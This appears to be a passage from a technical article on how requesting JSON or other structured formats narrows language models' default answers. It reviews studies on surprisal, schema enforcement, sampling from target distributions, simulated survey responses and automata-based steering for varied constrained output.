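Two models with the same default answer in chat may differ when the answer must be in JSON. When asked for a fruit, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra both named mango in all 20 chat replies. In JSON, Claude Fable 5 answered "mango" 19 times, while GPT-5.6 Terra answered "apple" all 20 times. A developer who tests a model in chat therefore can't assume that it will have the same default in JSON.

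### Is tool-use training the cause?

Only JSON and XML reliably narrowed the answers. Parikh attributes this mainly to tool-use training, because developers train models to answer in these formats, especially for calling tools, whereas models mostly encounter YAML and CSV as text to read. JSON and YAML also differed significantly in a direct comparison. But all four formats made "serendipity" more common, which Parikh takes as a sign that the original training text also contributes, perhaps because data fields in it often hold standard values.

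This explanation fits the results, but the study cannot confirm it. Without the training data, Parikh could not count how often each model had seen each format or what values the records contained. Parikh also could not compare a model with an otherwise identical one trained without tool-use examples, and tested only one wording per format. The brackets request was the only one that did not call the answer a "word", which may have contributed to its different result. Parikh cannot firmly explain why brackets made the answers more varied.

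In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each of its published training stages, in ordinary chat only. Its surprisal fell from 5.88 bits as a base model to 2.44 after training on example replies, then only to 2.15 after the remaining stages. Part of the first drop occurred because the model learned to answer the question at all. The base model already preferred many of the common answers. Given about six candidates per category, it ranked the other models' favourite first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

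The base OLMo model never produced "serendipity", but the word made up 14% of replies after the model was trained on examples. Those examples included a made-up tool for generating random words, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. The tool's results may have caused the increase, but they contained the word only 21 times, and its share of OLMo's answers fell to 2% by the final stage. Parikh proposes training one model with such examples and another without them, which would be a better test.

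A format in the prompt can have a similar effect. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) studied the markers that separate a user's message from a model's reply in *The Price of Format*. When they asked a model for random news 1,024 times, it covered a broad range of topics without the markers but mostly science with them. Five instruction-tuned models generally gave less varied answers with the markers, even when sampling was more random. This supports the idea that a format repeated throughout training can trigger a narrower set of answers, though these markers only surround the request and don't specify the form of the answer.

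### Enforcing the schema

Parikh also enforced the JSON schema on the 36 models whose providers supported this. Mean surprisal for these models was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 with the request and 1.53 with enforcement. The request therefore caused nearly all of the narrowing, much as it caused most of the accuracy loss that Lee and colleagues found in open-weight models.

The small effect of enforcement is expected, since almost all the models already followed the JSON request and a text field can hold any word. This left the software little to block, unlike in the earlier yes-or-no example.

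### Sampling and simulated choices

Narrower answers matter when software uses a model to suggest gifts, invent test customers or simulate survey respondents, but not when it extracts a value with one right answer, such as an invoice total. Parikh tested only one-word answers, so the size of the effect in longer records is unknown.

Asking for an unusual answer and letting the model think do not work well as remedies for default answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan". Thinking greatly reduced the preference for option letters in some models, but it made answers more conventional when many were valid. Among 25 models that let users turn thinking off, mean surprisal in chat was 2.10 bits without thinking and 1.54 bits with the default setting.

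A stricter test of sampling is to give the model a target distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to return A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It returned A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

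Jang and colleagues measured the error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. In the first example, a model that always returns A has an error of 0.3. Across five such tasks, eight ways of requesting one draw at a time gave mean errors between 0.43 and 0.52. The mean error fell to 0.03 when the model returned the whole distribution as probabilities in JSON. A program can then draw from those probabilities with a random number generator.

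The same change helped with real survey questions, where the model was not told the target. Simulating 100 people one at a time gave an error of 0.46 against the actual survey results, while asking once for the distribution gave 0.22, which is still large. The better result used JSON, so what the schema asks for can matter more than whether the answer is in JSON.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, reached a similar conclusion from 32 million answers that ten open-weight models simulated for four political surveys. Restricting the model to a JSON record with one of the permitted options was among the best ways to predict individuals' answers. For groups, a JSON record with a probability for every option worked well across all four surveys. Reading the answer from the first token's probabilities often did worse than either method.

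Models may give more realistic ratings when they answer in words instead of numbers. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, had models play shoppers and rate how likely they were to buy personal care products. When asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models usually answered 3, while real shoppers mostly answered 4 or 5. The researchers then let the models answer in a few words and compared the text with a reference statement for each rating. For GPT-4o, similarity to the human distribution rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

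Some of this gain probably comes from the conversion, which spreads each answer over all five ratings. When GPT-4o converted the text to a single number instead, similarity was 0.72. Answers can also be poor even when their distribution is realistic. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash nothing about the shopper, its similarity was 0.91, but it was much worse at predicting which products people preferred than when it had that information.

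### Steering towards unused forms

Constrained decoding can itself make outputs more varied if the software keeps track of which parts of the format the model has used. Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, built such a method on the finite automata described earlier:

1. The software counts how often the outputs so far have used each step between states of the automaton.
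2. For each allowed token, it finds the least-used step on the token's path and gives the token a bonus. The bonus for an unused step is 100 times as large as for a step used 99 times.
3. It reduces the bonus for tokens that lead back to states already visited in the current output, so that the model does not get stuck in a loop.

They generated 1,000 outputs per format with Qwen2.5 1.5B and compared the method with the Outlines engine. The JSON records held a name, a gender and an age. The last row of the table gives the Vendi score, roughly the number of effectively different records among the 1,000.

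| Measure | Outlines | Outlines, higher temperature | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| States reached, email addresses | 19% | 23% | 95% |
| States reached, colour codes | 17% | 32% | 62% |
| Vendi score, JSON records | 14.7 | 65.4 | 56.3 |

Steering was much better at finding rare forms, such as email addresses with quotation marks. For JSON records, a higher temperature produced slightly more variety than steering did. The higher temperature may also have lowered the records' quality, but Luan and colleagues measured quality only for ordinary text. In that text, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model, rose from 54.6 to 138.0 with steering and to more than 55,000 with the higher temperature. Steering reduced the average speed by about 11%.

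The extra variety is useful for testing software. When Luan and colleagues fed the generated email addresses to a program that validates them, the program ran 59% of its code branches, up from 46%. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reports that a form of the grammar-aligned decoding described earlier increased code coverage by about 12% for JSON test inputs. This kind of decoding cannot correct the model's own preference for certain answers.

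In a simulated population, some answers should be more common than others, because real people often give the same answer. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that generates survey records under a strict JSON schema. Its developers turned off the settings that discourage repetition, because these would have distorted how common each answer was.
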